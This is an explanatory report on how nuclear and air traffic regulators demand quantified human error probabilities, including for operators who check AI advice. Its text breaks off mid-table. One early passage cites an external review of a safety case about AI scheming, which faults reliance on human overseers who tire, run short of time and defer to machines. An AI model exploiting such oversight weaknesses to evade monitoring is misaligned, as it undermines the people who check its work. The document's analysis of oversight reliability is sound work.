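# Regulatory requirements for quantified human performance in AI-assisted operations

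## What a human error probability is, and what regulators can ask for instead

Nuclear power plants, aircraft and medical devices depend on people to act correctly at particular moments, and many of those people now work from the advice of automated or AI systems. Before such a system goes into service, the company behind it usually has to persuade a regulator that the risk is acceptable by submitting an argument and evidence, together called a safety case. The argument often relies on a person, such as an operator who is expected to notice if the software recommends the wrong valve. Analysts then give the operator credit, which means they lower their estimate of the risk because they expect somebody to act or catch the error. The question is whether anyone must state how often that person will fail.

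Regulators disagree about what evidence of human performance to require. In some fields they require a human error probability. In others they want to see people perform the task, or ask only that somebody competent be in charge. AI developers have begun to face the same question. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers objected that a Google DeepMind safety case relied on human oversight without adequately explaining what the overseers would do. They added that overseers tire of alerts, run short of time and show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough.

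### Errors divided by opportunities

A human error probability is the chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion when it is required. With enough observations, it can be estimated by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities. If technicians have to pick one valve out of a row of similar ones 600 times and pick the wrong one 3 times, the estimate is 3/600 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the same formula in its 2013 glossary of risk terms and warns against confusing probability with frequency, which counts events per unit of time. A probability of 0.005 means about one wrong valve a year at a plant where the task comes up 200 times a year, but about one every 20 years at a plant where it comes up ten times a year.

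Counting human errors requires a definition of failure. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Guide for incorporating human reliability analysis into probabilistic risk assessments* (2020), adopted from the engineering body IEEE, defines human error as a failure to meet specified criteria of accuracy, completeness, correctness, appropriateness or timeliness. An operator who opens the right valve after twelve minutes has made an error if the time limit was ten minutes, but not if it was fifteen.

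The usual 95% confidence interval around 3 errors in 600 attempts runs from about 0.001 to 0.015, and even a record of no errors in 600 would be compatible with a true value of 0.005. Nobody has 600 attempts to count for emergencies that a crew may never meet, so analysts use a family of methods called human reliability analysis. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course they taught at the NRC, divide the work into three phases: identifying the errors that people could make, placing them in a model of overall risk, and estimating a probability for each. The data that the NRC has gathered for such estimates range from plant and simulator records to laboratory experiments and expert judgment. Boring (2018), in *Overview of the 2017 Revision to IEEE Standard 1082*, cites an estimate of more than 60 methods.

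Most of these methods adjust for performance shaping factors, the conditions that raise or lower the chance of error. Some are personal, such as skill or stress, and others are environmental, such as noise or badly placed controls. A human error probability therefore applies only under particular conditions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* is an early and influential collection of these probabilities. In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) list the assumptions behind the handbook's figures: the plant is running normally, and the workers are under no unusual stress, wear no protective clothing and have held their posts for at least six months. Bell and Swain also acknowledge that most of the figures were extrapolated from similar tasks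 outside nuclear plants, and that the uncertainty bounds were based on judgment.

Nobody can judge a plant's safety from a human error probability alone. Analysts feed it into a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure probabilities of equipment and people to estimate how often accidents would happen. The NRC's glossary gives the example of a parachutist, who comes to harm only if the main parachute and then the reserve fail. Suppose the main parachute fails once in 1,000 jumps and the jumper has to open the reserve by hand. The model would include the jumper's failure to open it as a human failure event, the term for a human failure represented in a risk model. If the human error probability is 0.005 and the reserve always works when opened, the chance of disaster on any one jump is 0.001 × 0.005, or five in a million. The 0.005 has to be the probability for a jumper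 already falling under a failed main parachute, rather than one practicing on the ground.

Analysts can also assess human reliability without estimating a probability. IEC notes a growing emphasis on this qualitative human reliability analysis, which helps explain how people contribute to a system's performance, but IEC calls for quantitative analysis in a probabilistic risk assessment. Human factors engineering, the work of designing equipment, procedures and staffing to fit what people can do, does not require a probability either.

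### Mistakes that nobody catches

When the person's task is to check a machine, the parachutist's multiplication takes this form:

$$P(\text{uncaught mistake}) = P(\text{advice wrong}) \times P(\text{person does not catch it} \mid \text{advice wrong})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 2% of cases. If its user misses one wrong answer in ten, 0.2% of cases end in an uncaught mistake; if the user misses half, 1% do. Wrong advice includes silence, as when an operator does not react to a danger because the computer raised no alarm (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009, *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support*).

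The expression is part of a longer one that Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) worked out in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* for experts who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious features. The longer expression adds the cancers that both the software and the reader miss to those that the software marks correctly but the reader fails to act on. The second group sets a minimum miss rate that will remain however good the software becomes, unless the reader changes too.

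Developers can estimate the chance of wrong advice by running the software on cases with known answers. The dispute is over the chance that the person does not catch a wrong answer. That chance depends on both the person and the machine, and it can be observed only when the machine is wrong. If a tool errs once in 1,000 cases, 10,000 cases give about ten chances to observe whether the person catches the error. The NRC has published figures on how often control room operators fail to catch and correct errors when checking themselves or one another, but these may not apply to a person checking software.

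A person's miss rate when working alone may not apply when they work with an AI tool. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that evaluators should judge AI safety assistants by the joint reliability of person and machine. In the paper's example, a laboratory researcher who spots 80% of hazards works with an AI system that spots 70%. Multiplying the two miss rates, 0.2 × 0.3, leaves 6% of hazards unnoticed, against 20% for the researcher alone. This calculation holds only if the researcher is as alert to the hazards the system misses as to all the others. If the researcher, hearing no warning, overlooks half of those hazards, the figure is 15%. If the researcher overlooks two thirds of them, it is 20%, and the assistant brings no gain even if the researcher heeds every warning. Radpour recognises the problem and names uncritical deference to wrong output as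 the most dangerous case, but holds that errors stay largely uncorrelated when AI serves as an adviser or auditor, an assumption for which a regulator would want evidence.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) treats independence as an idealised case in which neither the person nor the algorithm has seen the other's output, which isn't true of people who use the algorithm's advice. The paper also separates two ways a person can reach a wrong decision after wrong advice. The person may have been wrong to begin with, or may have abandoned a correct judgment, which the paper associates with automation bias. Testing the person alone cannot show how often people abandon correct judgments.

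Even a reader who ignored the software would tend to fail on the same cases as the software, because some cases are hard for both. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures that they say are of a realistic order of magnitude.

| Cancers | Share in a trial | Share in practice | Software misses | Reader misses, given that the software missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 7% | 18% |
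| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 41% | 90% |

On average, the reader in the trial fails to catch 61% of the cancers the software misses. In practice, where difficult cancers are rarer, the average drops to 46%, although neither the reader nor the software has changed. In the trial, the software misses 13.8% of cancers and the reader, using it, misses 23.5%. If these failures were independent, both would miss 3.2% of cancers, but the figures in the table give 8.4%. Strigini and colleagues add that as readers get to know the tool, they will become more complacent or better at spotting its failures. A trial therefore measures the chance of an uncaught mistake for one mix of cases and one level of familiarity with the tool, and anyone who applies the result elsewhere has to argue that neither difference matters.

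### What legal force the texts have

Requirements for human performance appear in texts with very different legal force. Applicants must follow a binding rule, such as a statute or regulation, and a regulator can refuse or withdraw approval if they breach it. An acceptable means of compliance, a term from European aviation, is a non-binding text in which a regulator describes one accepted way to meet a binding rule. Applicants may propose another way but must then show that it satisfies the rule, so most have good reason to use the regulator's method.

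Guidance is looser, and consists of a regulator's advice on how to do the work well. The NRC's good practices for human reliability analysis are guidance of this kind. They are not tied to a particular method, and IEC describes them as desirable but not required. Regulators also write reviewers' manuals, which set out what their own staff should look for in an application. These manuals don't directly bind applicants, but an applicant who ignores one can expect questions.

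Committees of experts write consensus standards through bodies such as IEC and IEEE. Using these standards is voluntary, though the word "standard" can suggest otherwise. Boring points out that IEEE Standard 1082, which IEC adopted, is a guide to best practice and is not binding; IEEE ranks guides as the least mandatory of its documents. A consensus standard gains force when a regulator relies on it. The NRC, for example, accepts the use of a national consensus standard, supplemented by its staff's positions, as one way to show that a probabilistic risk assessment is acceptable.

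### Five kinds of demand

Regulators' requirements for human performance fall into five levels, from the most numerical to the least, whichever document they appear in.

1. The regulator requires a human error probability. The applicant has to submit a figure, such as 0.005, and defend the method behind it.
2. The regulator allows a probability, or implies one by setting a target for the system as a whole.
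3. The regulator requires a demonstration of performance against a criterion, for example that crews complete an action within ten minutes.
4. The regulator requires a design process, in which the maker looks for the errors that users could make and ranks them by the severity of the harm.
5. The law or the regulator makes oversight a duty and attaches no measure to it.

A system target can imply a human error probability even if no one states it. Suppose a regulator tolerates one accident in a million operations, the AI gives wrong advice in one operation in 1,000, and wrong advice always leads to an accident if the person misses it. The person must then miss wrong advice no more than once in every 1,000 times it occurs.

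A demonstration provides a different kind of evidence. If all twenty crews in a trial succeed, they meet the criterion, but the result is still statistically compatible with a failure probability of up to about 14%. If the AI's advice was correct in every trial, the demonstration also does not show whether crews would catch a mistake in it.

Ranking errors by severity ignores likelihood, so an error that could kill a patient ranks above one that would cause a bruise, however rare the fatal error is. A duty of oversight alone does not even define success. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as what people deliberately do to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task by enough, and it includes detecting errors. A regulator who adopted that definition would still have to decide how much risk reduction is enough.

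The steps rank demands by how much measurement they require, not by how strict they are. A legislature can make oversight a legal duty, enforced by fines, without requiring anyone to measure it, while a request for a probability may appear in guidance that applicants are free to satisfy in some other way.

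## Nuclear risk assessment: where a human error probability is required

The NRC comes closer than most regulators to requiring a human error probability. Its regulations do not explicitly require one, but some require a probabilistic risk assessment, which an analyst cannot complete without assigning probabilities to operator failures.

### The case for a number

Defenders of the human error probability argue that a risk model without one still assumes a value, either 0 or 1, and that both are harder to justify than an estimate such as 0.05. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in 100 years, the automatic backup fails once in 100 demands, and an operator then has to start a last pump by hand. With a human error probability of 0.05, the model gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or five core-damage accidents in a million years. Leaving out the operator's failure sets that probability to 0,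 and the accident no longer appears in the results. Leaving out the operator altogether sets it to 1, as though nobody were in the control room, and the estimate is 20 times higher.

A second argument for requiring human error probabilities is historical. *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* (Hamza, 2024) traces the practice to WASH-1400, the 1975 study that first assessed the overall accident risk of US commercial reactors. In one of its accident sequences, the frequency of a radioactive release depended heavily on whether operators lined up the plant's systems correctly. The study team named human failures, along with testing and maintenance, as an important reason its estimates of system failure were rather high. It also concluded that small coolant leaks posed more risk than the large pipe breaks that most engineers worried about, a conclusion many nuclear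 engineers rejected. Four years later, a small leak at Three Mile Island led to a partial meltdown after operators misread the situation and throttled the emergency cooling.

Three Mile Island is strong evidence for including operators in risk models, but it also suggests that the resulting estimates may be incomplete. The operators there took a harmful action rather than forgetting a required one. Analysts call this an error of commission, and most risk assessments still leave such errors out.

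### From the regulation to the number

In early 2025, the obligation was firmest for reactors licensed under Part 52 of the NRC's regulations, which allows a single combined license to build and operate a plant. Applicants for a combined license or a certified design had to describe their probabilistic risk assessment and its results. Section 50.71(h) also required holders of a combined license to complete an assessment of core damage and radioactive release by the scheduled fuel-loading date and upgrade it every four years. The scope of that assessment depended on which consensus standards the NRC had endorsed a year before the fuel-loading date, so voluntary standards helped define a legal requirement. In October 2024 the NRC also proposed Part 53, a licensing route for reactors of any technology. It would require a risk assessment for every plant that used it.

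Most US plants are older, and the NRC licensed them under Part 50, which contained no such standing requirement. In 1988 the NRC asked owners to examine their plants for weaknesses in severe accidents, and they built risk assessments to do it. Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues (2014) write in *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process* that all US plants are required to have one, which describes practice more accurately than it describes the law. An older plant needs a risk assessment that satisfies the NRC when its owner chooses a route that depends on one. For example, Section 50.69 lets an owner relax the special treatment of equipment that matters little to safety if a peer-reviewed risk assessment supports the classification. Owners also use risk results to justify other license changes. An owner who wants none of these things can stay with the traditional engineering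 rules.

The NRC's staff estimate human error probabilities when they run their own risk models to judge the significance of inspection findings and operating events. A plant that never volunteered an estimate may therefore have to dispute the NRC's.

In Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC endorses, with clarifications, a consensus standard for risk assessments from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). That standard contains the human reliability requirements. The requirement for a human error probability appears only there, not in the binding rule or in the non-binding guidance that connects the rule to the standard.

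Revision 3 of the guide, issued in December 2020, endorsed the standard's 2009 edition, but ASME and ANS substantially rewrote the standard in 2022. The rewrite removed Capability Category III, the most demanding of three grades of analysis, on the ground that Category II already requires realistic treatment of whatever matters most to risk. ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) then made mostly editorial changes. It expanded only two requirements, HR-G3 and HR-H2, both on human reliability. In the 2009 edition, these covered performance shaping factors and the conditions for crediting recovery.

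These requirements could change. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules by late November 2026. The order called for data-backed thresholds to limit safety assessments to credible, realistic risks, but did not mention human reliability. An executive order cannot amend a regulation by itself, so each requirement for a risk assessment stands until the NRC changes it through rulemaking. Applicants therefore need to check the current wording. If the NRC dropped the requirement for new reactors, human error probabilities would remain mainly in applications for risk-informed changes and in the staff's own calculations.

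In the United Kingdom, inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also expect to see a human error probability. British law requires a plant's operating company to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, but does not prescribe a method. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which guide its inspectors, call for a suitable and sufficient probabilistic analysis as part of the safety case and set numerical targets for accident risk. The analysis should also cover human actions that affect safety. The company has to justify the method it chose.

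### What analysts have to do

The standard sets out what analysts must do but not how to do it. For guidance, they can turn to the NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005), which the agency wrote because practitioners were treating human performance inconsistently.

Analysts first sort human failures by when they happen. Before an accident starts, a technician may leave a valve closed after a test, and nobody notices until the plant needs it. After it starts, operators may fail to diagnose the problem or carry out the response. The standard has separate requirements for each group. Human errors that start an accident usually get no separate entry, because the records analysts use to estimate how often accidents start already include those caused by people.

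A large model contains too many human failure events to study each in depth, so analysts first give them deliberately high screening values. The NRC recommends that no screening value be lower than 0.01 for an error before the accident or 0.1 for one after it. If several errors occur in the same accident sequence, their joint value should be no lower than 0.005 for errors before the accident or 0.05 for errors after it. Without the joint limits, three errors at 0.01 each would multiply to one in a million, and the software might discard the sequence as negligible before anyone had checked whether the errors share a cause.

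Errors that turn out to matter then need a detailed estimate. High screening values look like the cautious choice, but if analysts leave them in place, the model exaggerates some human actions and makes other failures look less important than they are. For actions in the control room, the NRC wants analysts always to consider the following performance shaping factors:

- training and experience
- procedures
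- the clarity of the instruments
- the time available and the time needed
- how the crew works as a team

Other conditions, such as smoke or the need for a special tool, matter in particular situations. Analysts are supposed to learn about these conditions by walking through the plant, talking to operators and watching simulator exercises. An operator might tell them, for instance, that a crew is reluctant to restart the reactor's coolant pumps even though the procedure directs it. Detailed analyses typically give human error probabilities of about 0.01 to 0.0001 for errors before an accident, and 0.1 to 0.0001 for errors after it.

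Analysts may also credit recovery, the chance that someone corrects an error. A later check by a second person might cut the error probability by a factor of ten, and a test after maintenance might cut it by another factor of ten. The reductions multiply only if the checks are independent. The NRC does not allow credit for two checks when both people work from the same or similar job aids and cues. Analysts should not normally credit an action during an accident if it would be heroic, such as entering an area of extreme radiation, or if the crew has no procedure or training for it.

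Each detailed probability needs a mean value and, if it matters to the decision, some account of its uncertainty. The upper bound is typically 10 to 100 times the lower bound, and sometimes more. Part of that spread comes from conditions that vary by chance. Suppose operators fail with probability 0.01 when the alarms are clear and 0.1 when many irrelevant alarms sound, which happens half the time. The mean is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.055, which describes neither situation. Finally, the analyst ranks all the human failure events by probability and checks whether the order makes sense. A simple action with a clear cue and plenty of time should not be rated as more error-prone than a complicated one done from memory.

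### One operator action, step by step

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) describes the agency staff's method for calculating human error probabilities. The method grew partly out of a request by the agency's commissioners for either a single method or guidance on when to use each one. The NRC accepts it for risk assessments meant to be consistent with Regulatory Guide 1.200.

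One example is feed and bleed, which operators use when a pressurized water reactor can no longer shed heat through its steam generators. They pump cold water into the reactor and let hot water out through a relief valve. The analyst assesses this action in eight steps.

1. Write the story of the accident and its timeline, and note the conditions that would help or hinder the crew.
2. Define the human failure event, for example "operators fail to start feed and bleed before the core is damaged", and find the critical tasks, those whose failure would make the whole action fail.
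3. Decide how each critical task could fail. The method has five failure modes: in detecting information, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the action, and coordinating between teams.
4. Work out which of 20 performance shaping factors apply to each failure mode.
5. Calculate $P_c$, the chance that the crew fails even with enough time.
6. Calculate $P_t$, the chance that the crew runs out of time.
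7. Combine the two.
8. Examine the uncertainties and the dependence on other human failures, and document the result.

For the fifth step, three of the 20 factors supply a base probability for each failure mode: how familiar the scenario is, how complex the task is, and whether the information is available and reliable. The other 17 act as weights. The NRC took the base values and weights from a database of human error data. If $P_0$ is the base probability and $w_i$ are the weights, the probability of a failure mode, before any credit for recovery, is

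$$P = P_0\left(1 + \sum_i (w_i - 1)\right)$$

The weights therefore add rather than multiply. The values in the rest of this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the base probability of a wrong decision is 0.001, poor procedures carry a weight of 2 and time pressure a weight of 4. The multiplier is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, and the probability is 0.005. Let failure to detect the problem have a probability of 0.001, failure to understand it 0.002, and failure to carry out the action 0.002. No second team is involved. The chance that at least one of the four occurs is

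$$P_c = 1 - (0.999)(0.998)(0.995)(0.998) \approx 0.010$$

The sixth step compares two uncertain times. Say the cue for feed and bleed appears 10 minutes after the reactor shuts down, and the action stops being useful at 45 minutes. The crew has about 35 minutes, give or take 4. It needs about 12 minutes to recognize the situation and decide, and 8 to act, which makes 20, give or take 6. If both times follow a normal distribution, with those margins as standard deviations, the crew needs more time than it has in about 1.9% of cases. The final probability is

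$$P = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t) = 1 - (0.990)(0.981) \approx 0.029$$

About two thirds of that total comes from the chance of running out of time. If the crew had 10 more minutes, $P_t$ would fall to about 0.0003 and the total to about 0.010. Retraining the crew to make better decisions could not help as much, because eliminating decision errors entirely would lower the total by only 0.005. Plant managers can use this comparison even if the estimates aren't accurate to the third decimal place. It also helps to explain why the NRC sometimes asks for a demonstration of the time margin instead of a probability.

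The NRC insists that analysts finish the first four steps before they use the software. An analyst who picks factors from a menu without doing those steps first may count one difficulty twice or miss another, and a second analyst may choose different factors.

### When one failure makes the next more likely

The eighth step includes dependence, the tendency of one human failure to make another more likely. A crew that has misunderstood an accident may get the next action wrong for the same reason. WASH-1400 already allowed for this effect, which it called coupling. The Sandia handbook gave formulas for it in the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), and many later methods use them.

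The formulas, taken from Hamza, give the probability that a second task fails if the first has failed. $N$ is the second task's probability of failure on its own. The last two columns assume that each task on its own fails with probability 0.01.

| Dependence | Second failure, given the first | With N = 0.01 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
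| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Moving from zero to high dependence multiplies the joint probability by about 50. The choice of dependence level can matter far more than the quality of the estimate for the second task. If that task fails only once in 10,000 attempts on its own, even low dependence raises the rate to about one in 20, so a better estimate of the one in 10,000 would change almost nothing. This effect is intentional, because the handbook treats the behavior of people whose tasks are linked as different in kind from that of people whose tasks are not.

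The levels of dependence are based on descriptions of working relationships. If a shift supervisor checks an operator in a newly formed crew, an analyst might assume low dependence. If the operator checks the supervisor, the analyst might assume high dependence, because people avoid questioning their superiors, especially under stress. The handbook describes true independence as uncommon and recommends assuming low dependence unless the analyst is sure there is none. SPAR-H, a simpler method developed for the NRC, is stricter about long chains of error. Its worksheet never yields zero dependence, and it requires at least moderate dependence for a third error in a series and at least high dependence for a fourth.

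Grobbelaar and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose probabilities of failure are 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.01. If the actions are independent, the probability that all three fail is 1 in 100 million. With dependence, the second and third probabilities rise to 0.5 and 0.06, and the probability that all three fail rises to 0.0003. This is 30,000 times higher, so a sequence that looked negligible could dominate the plant's risk.

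The standard requires analysts to search for these combinations before the software discards unlikely sequences. Analysts usually do this by setting every human error probability to 1 and seeing which combinations appear. In one model with 89 human failure events, Grobbelaar and colleagues found 1,292 combinations. In another with 160 events, the computer could not finish the search at that setting, and with the probabilities lowered to 0.1 it found 24,331. That is too many to examine by hand, so software assigns the levels of dependence by rule and analysts review the combinations that seem important.

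### A floor under the joint probability

Multiplying several human error probabilities can produce an implausibly low figure, even after a careful analysis of dependence. In its good practices, the NRC suggested that the joint probability of all the human failures in a sequence should not fall below about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower value. It reasoned that models leave out rare events, such as an operator's heart attack, that could make every action fail at once.

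Analysts have often read the suggested minimum for joint human error probabilities as an absolute limit, according to Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*. They wrote the paper for the Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities fund, and two consultancies. They concede several points in favor of a minimum. Without one, a sequence may drop out of the results, and then no reviewer will see that the analyst wrongly assumed independence. The quality of dependence analyses varies widely across the industry. Existing methods also omit factors that cause crews to fail, such as a poor safety culture or an accumulation of distractions. They cite a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved between 6 and 12 small failures that would not have mattered individually.

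Their main objection is that a floor counts the same cause twice. Suppose an initial fault can lead to core damage through either of two combinations of human failures, and the analyst raises both combinations to the floor of 0.00001. The model adds them and gets 0.00002 per occurrence of the fault. But if the floor represents the chance of a heart attack, a single heart attack causes both combinations, and the right total is 0.00001. The error grows with hundreds of combinations. A floor also gives the same value to a scenario with two or three chances to recover and one with four or five, which hides a difference that managers would want to know about when planning training. In some models, it also makes the calculation much slower.

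Presley and colleagues would leave the floor out of the main model and apply it in a separate trial calculation, at either 0.00001 or 0.000001. If the plant still meets the NRC's risk guidelines, the analyst records the result and stops. If it does not, the analyst identifies the sequences responsible and explains in writing why the crew would or would not cope with each. Grobbelaar and colleagues similarly consider a floor necessary only in Category I assessments, where nobody has analyzed dependence in detail.

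The double-counting argument is arithmetically sound, though the industry has an interest in lower joint probabilities because lower estimates of risk make license changes easier to justify. The weaker part of the proposal is the trial calculation, which needs a value for the floor. Presley and colleagues admit that neither of their candidates has any particular technical basis, and that both are convenient partly because they match common decision thresholds. Observation cannot establish the right value either, because at a joint probability of 0.00001, crews would have to face the sequence 100,000 times before one failure could be expected. This is an extreme case of the wider doubt about whether human error can be estimated well enough to use in regulation.

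### No factor for AI advice

None of IDHEAS-ECA's 20 performance shaping factors is named for advice from AI or other software, nor is any factor in the NRC's good practices or the 2009 edition of the standard. An analyst modeling an operator with an AI adviser would have to adapt existing factors. The NRC describes its method as technology neutral, and three of the factors are closely related. They cover whether information is available and reliable, whether the workings of the plant's control systems are transparent to the crew, and how displays and controls are designed. An analyst could treat wrong advice as unreliable information and raise the probability of misunderstanding accordingly. This would capture how misleading the advice was, but might not capture how much the operator had come to trust a tool with a long record of being right.

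The THERP formulas describe how one human failure affects another, but a risk model would treat wrong advice from software as an equipment failure. The analyst would therefore still need a separate estimate of how often the operator fails to notice that the advice is wrong. A cautious reviewer might apply the ban on crediting two checks that rely on the same cues, particularly if the operator and the software read the same instruments.

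A more basic difficulty is that analysts seldom model errors of commission, the type an operator makes by following a wrong recommendation. The crew at Three Mile Island made an error of this type. Analysts leave such errors out because, as Presley and colleagues explain, a normal risk assessment assumes, among other things, that operators trust and follow tested procedures and that their instruments are available and reliable. Under those assumptions, a crew has little reason to take a harmful step. The NRC recommended in 2005 that future assessments include the important errors of commission. At a minimum, it wanted analysts to check that a change to a plant had not created conditions that make them more likely, and the first such condition it named was wrong or inadequate information reaching the crew. That check would apply to installing an AI adviser.

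## European air traffic control: numbers for the system, and how controllers enter them

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by watching displays and radioing instructions to pilots. In 2001, European regulators limited how often the whole service may contribute to an accident, but European rules do not specify a human error probability for controllers. A provider that wants to show by calculation that a new system stays within the limit needs some figure for the performance of the controllers who will use it.

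### A limit for the whole service

EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organization that coordinates air traffic across Europe, set the limit in *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), better known as ESARR 4. ESARR 4 required every provider of air traffic management (ATM) services to assess the risk of any change to its system, which included people and procedures as well as equipment. The provider had to identify the hazards and rate each by its worst credible effect, from class 1 (an accident, such as a mid-air collision) to class 5 (no effect on safety). It then had to work out how often it could tolerate each hazard.

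For accidents, EUROCONTROL set the maximum at 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about one per 65 million flight hours. The limit covers accidents that would not have happened without a failure in air traffic management, whether by a machine or a controller. EUROCONTROL left the limits for the other four classes blank until it had collected enough incident data. Requirements for aircraft systems, which regulators certify without assigning a probability to crew error, continued to apply separately.

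The limit describes the performance of air traffic management across a country or the whole of Europe, so a provider cannot compare a single hazard with it directly. Someone first has to divide it up. EUROCONTROL suggested doing so by phase of flight or type of accident but did not supply a method. Suppose a provider splits the limit equally among 100 hazards, which leaves each with 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. One hazard is that an airport display swaps the labels of two aircraft on the ground, and the controller sends the wrong one onto a runway. In this invented case, the display swaps labels once in a million flight hours, and one in 100 of the swaps that controllers miss ends in a collision. The highest tolerable probability that a controller misses a swap is then

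$$\frac{1.55 \times 10^{-10}}{10^{-6} \times 10^{-2}} = 0.0155$$

or about one in 65. No rule mentions that figure, but it follows from the limit once engineers have estimated the other terms.

*Human error data collection* (2008), a paper from EUROCONTROL's Experimental Centre and the University of Birmingham, draws the same inference for the whole service. The service depended heavily on people and European safety cases now required quantified assessments, so it needed human error probabilities like those in nuclear power. In *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, a paper on their method for estimating controllers' errors, Gibson and Kirwan argued that numbers also give engineers and human factors specialists a common language. If an engineer can state how often a component will fail, the specialists should be able to state whether the person working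 with it is more or less reliable. Otherwise nobody knows which of the two to improve. Gibson and Kirwan acknowledged that some colleagues might doubt whether human performance fits into fault trees, the branching diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes. They replied that safety cases already used fault trees, and that human factors would have little influence on those cases without numbers.

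Under ESARR 4, EUROCONTROL accepted a mix of calculation and qualitative argument, including professional judgment, as evidence that a provider had met its objectives. *Quantitative Safety Levels*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, cites international guidance that lets an assessment rest on operational judgment when a change does not lend itself to a numerical level. A provider could therefore calculate how often the display fails and argue in words that controllers will notice the failures. But if the rest of the calculation holds, calling the controllers reliable enough implies that they miss no more than one swap in 65.

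EUROCONTROL's explanatory material, which SKYbrary summarizes, gives further reasons for using numbers. Numbers prevent countries from interpreting the same verbal category as different frequencies, and they let manufacturers design to a figure without analyzing the entire system. Providers can also check the figures against their records later. That check is of little use for the rarest accidents, because a hazard held to 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour would cause one accident in about 6.5 billion flight hours. The records could test only the more frequent events that precede an accident, such as swapped labels and how often controllers spotted them.

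### What EU law accepts

EU law has since relaxed the demand for numbers. A 2011 regulation required providers to derive quantitative safety levels for all their systems "whenever practicable". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) repealed it. In the new regulation, ATS.OR.205 requires air traffic service providers to assess a change and give assurance that it is safe. ATS.OR.210 covers the safety criteria that the change must meet.

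The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the acceptable means of compliance with both provisions. Under its *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATS* (2017), the criteria must support a risk analysis that is "objective, whether risk is expressed numerically or not". EASA adds in the accompanying guidance that criteria based on quantified risk "may not always be possible or desirable". A provider may instead use recognized standards, the safety record of the existing system or a similar one, or a proxy (something measurable that rises and falls with the risk). EASA does not rank quantified risk above these alternatives. The amendments in the consolidated rules, EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Air Traffic Management/Air Navigation Services (ATM/ANS)* (2025), concern other subjects, such as information security and equipment.

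EASA requires a proxy to have a justifiable causal link to the harm, to be separate enough from other proxies to treat independently, and to be something the provider can measure with adequate certainty. The provider does not have to know how much the risk changes when the proxy does. For example, a control tower that replaces paper flight strips with electronic ones could measure how long controllers spend looking down instead of out of the window. More time looking down means more risk, although nobody can say how many accidents an extra 5% would cause. The provider could film controllers and track their eyes in a simulator as they handle the same traffic with paper and electronic strips, and require that the time spent looking down not increase significantly.

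A human error rate can also be a proxy. In another of EASA's examples, flicker from the blades of a new wind farm distracts controllers in a nearby tower. Darker window glass would reduce the flicker but make aircraft harder to see. The provider simulates the tower with different kinds of glass and measures how often controllers make errors in detecting what is happening on the airfield. As the glass darkens, the error rate falls and then rises, but even at its lowest it is higher than before the wind farm was built. The provider cannot subtract the benefit of, say, a better radar from this increase, because a proxy and a risk have no common unit. It can only argue, in EASA's words "convincingly, albeit subjectively", that the improvement is large enough to compensate.

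The wind farm example uses an observed error rate only for comparison with the present tower, so it requires neither human reliability analysis nor an estimate of how often an error leads to a collision. A provider could test an AI adviser similarly by giving controllers some deliberately wrong advice in a simulator and comparing their decisions with those they make now. The test would show whether wrong advice makes their decisions worse, but the result could not be converted into a figure to compare with the 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ limit without the causal estimates that the proxy was chosen to avoid.

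If the provider chooses to express its criteria as risk, it needs a probability for the controller's performance. In its guidance for that route, EASA asks for the probabilities that safeguards will succeed or fail, and a controller who is supposed to notice a swapped label is a safeguard. On either route, the provider may also have to set requirements for people, such as accuracy, response time or reliability at a task. Once the change is in service, the provider has to monitor whether the assumptions in its safety case still hold.

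### From a type of task to a probability

Providers that calculate risk need a source of human error probabilities. In *CARA*, Kirwan and Gibson (2007) explained that providers could not simply borrow a method from nuclear power, because controllers do different work and their industry had almost no data on how often they make errors. Incident reports showed what kinds of error occur but gave little information about frequency, partly because people in air traffic control are so good at correcting errors before they cause harm that some errors may never be recorded.

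The Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA) method takes its arithmetic from HEART, a general method published in 1986. Analysts first match the controller's task to one of 13 generic task types, each with its own error probability. Six of them are shown here.

| Generic task | Probability of error | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
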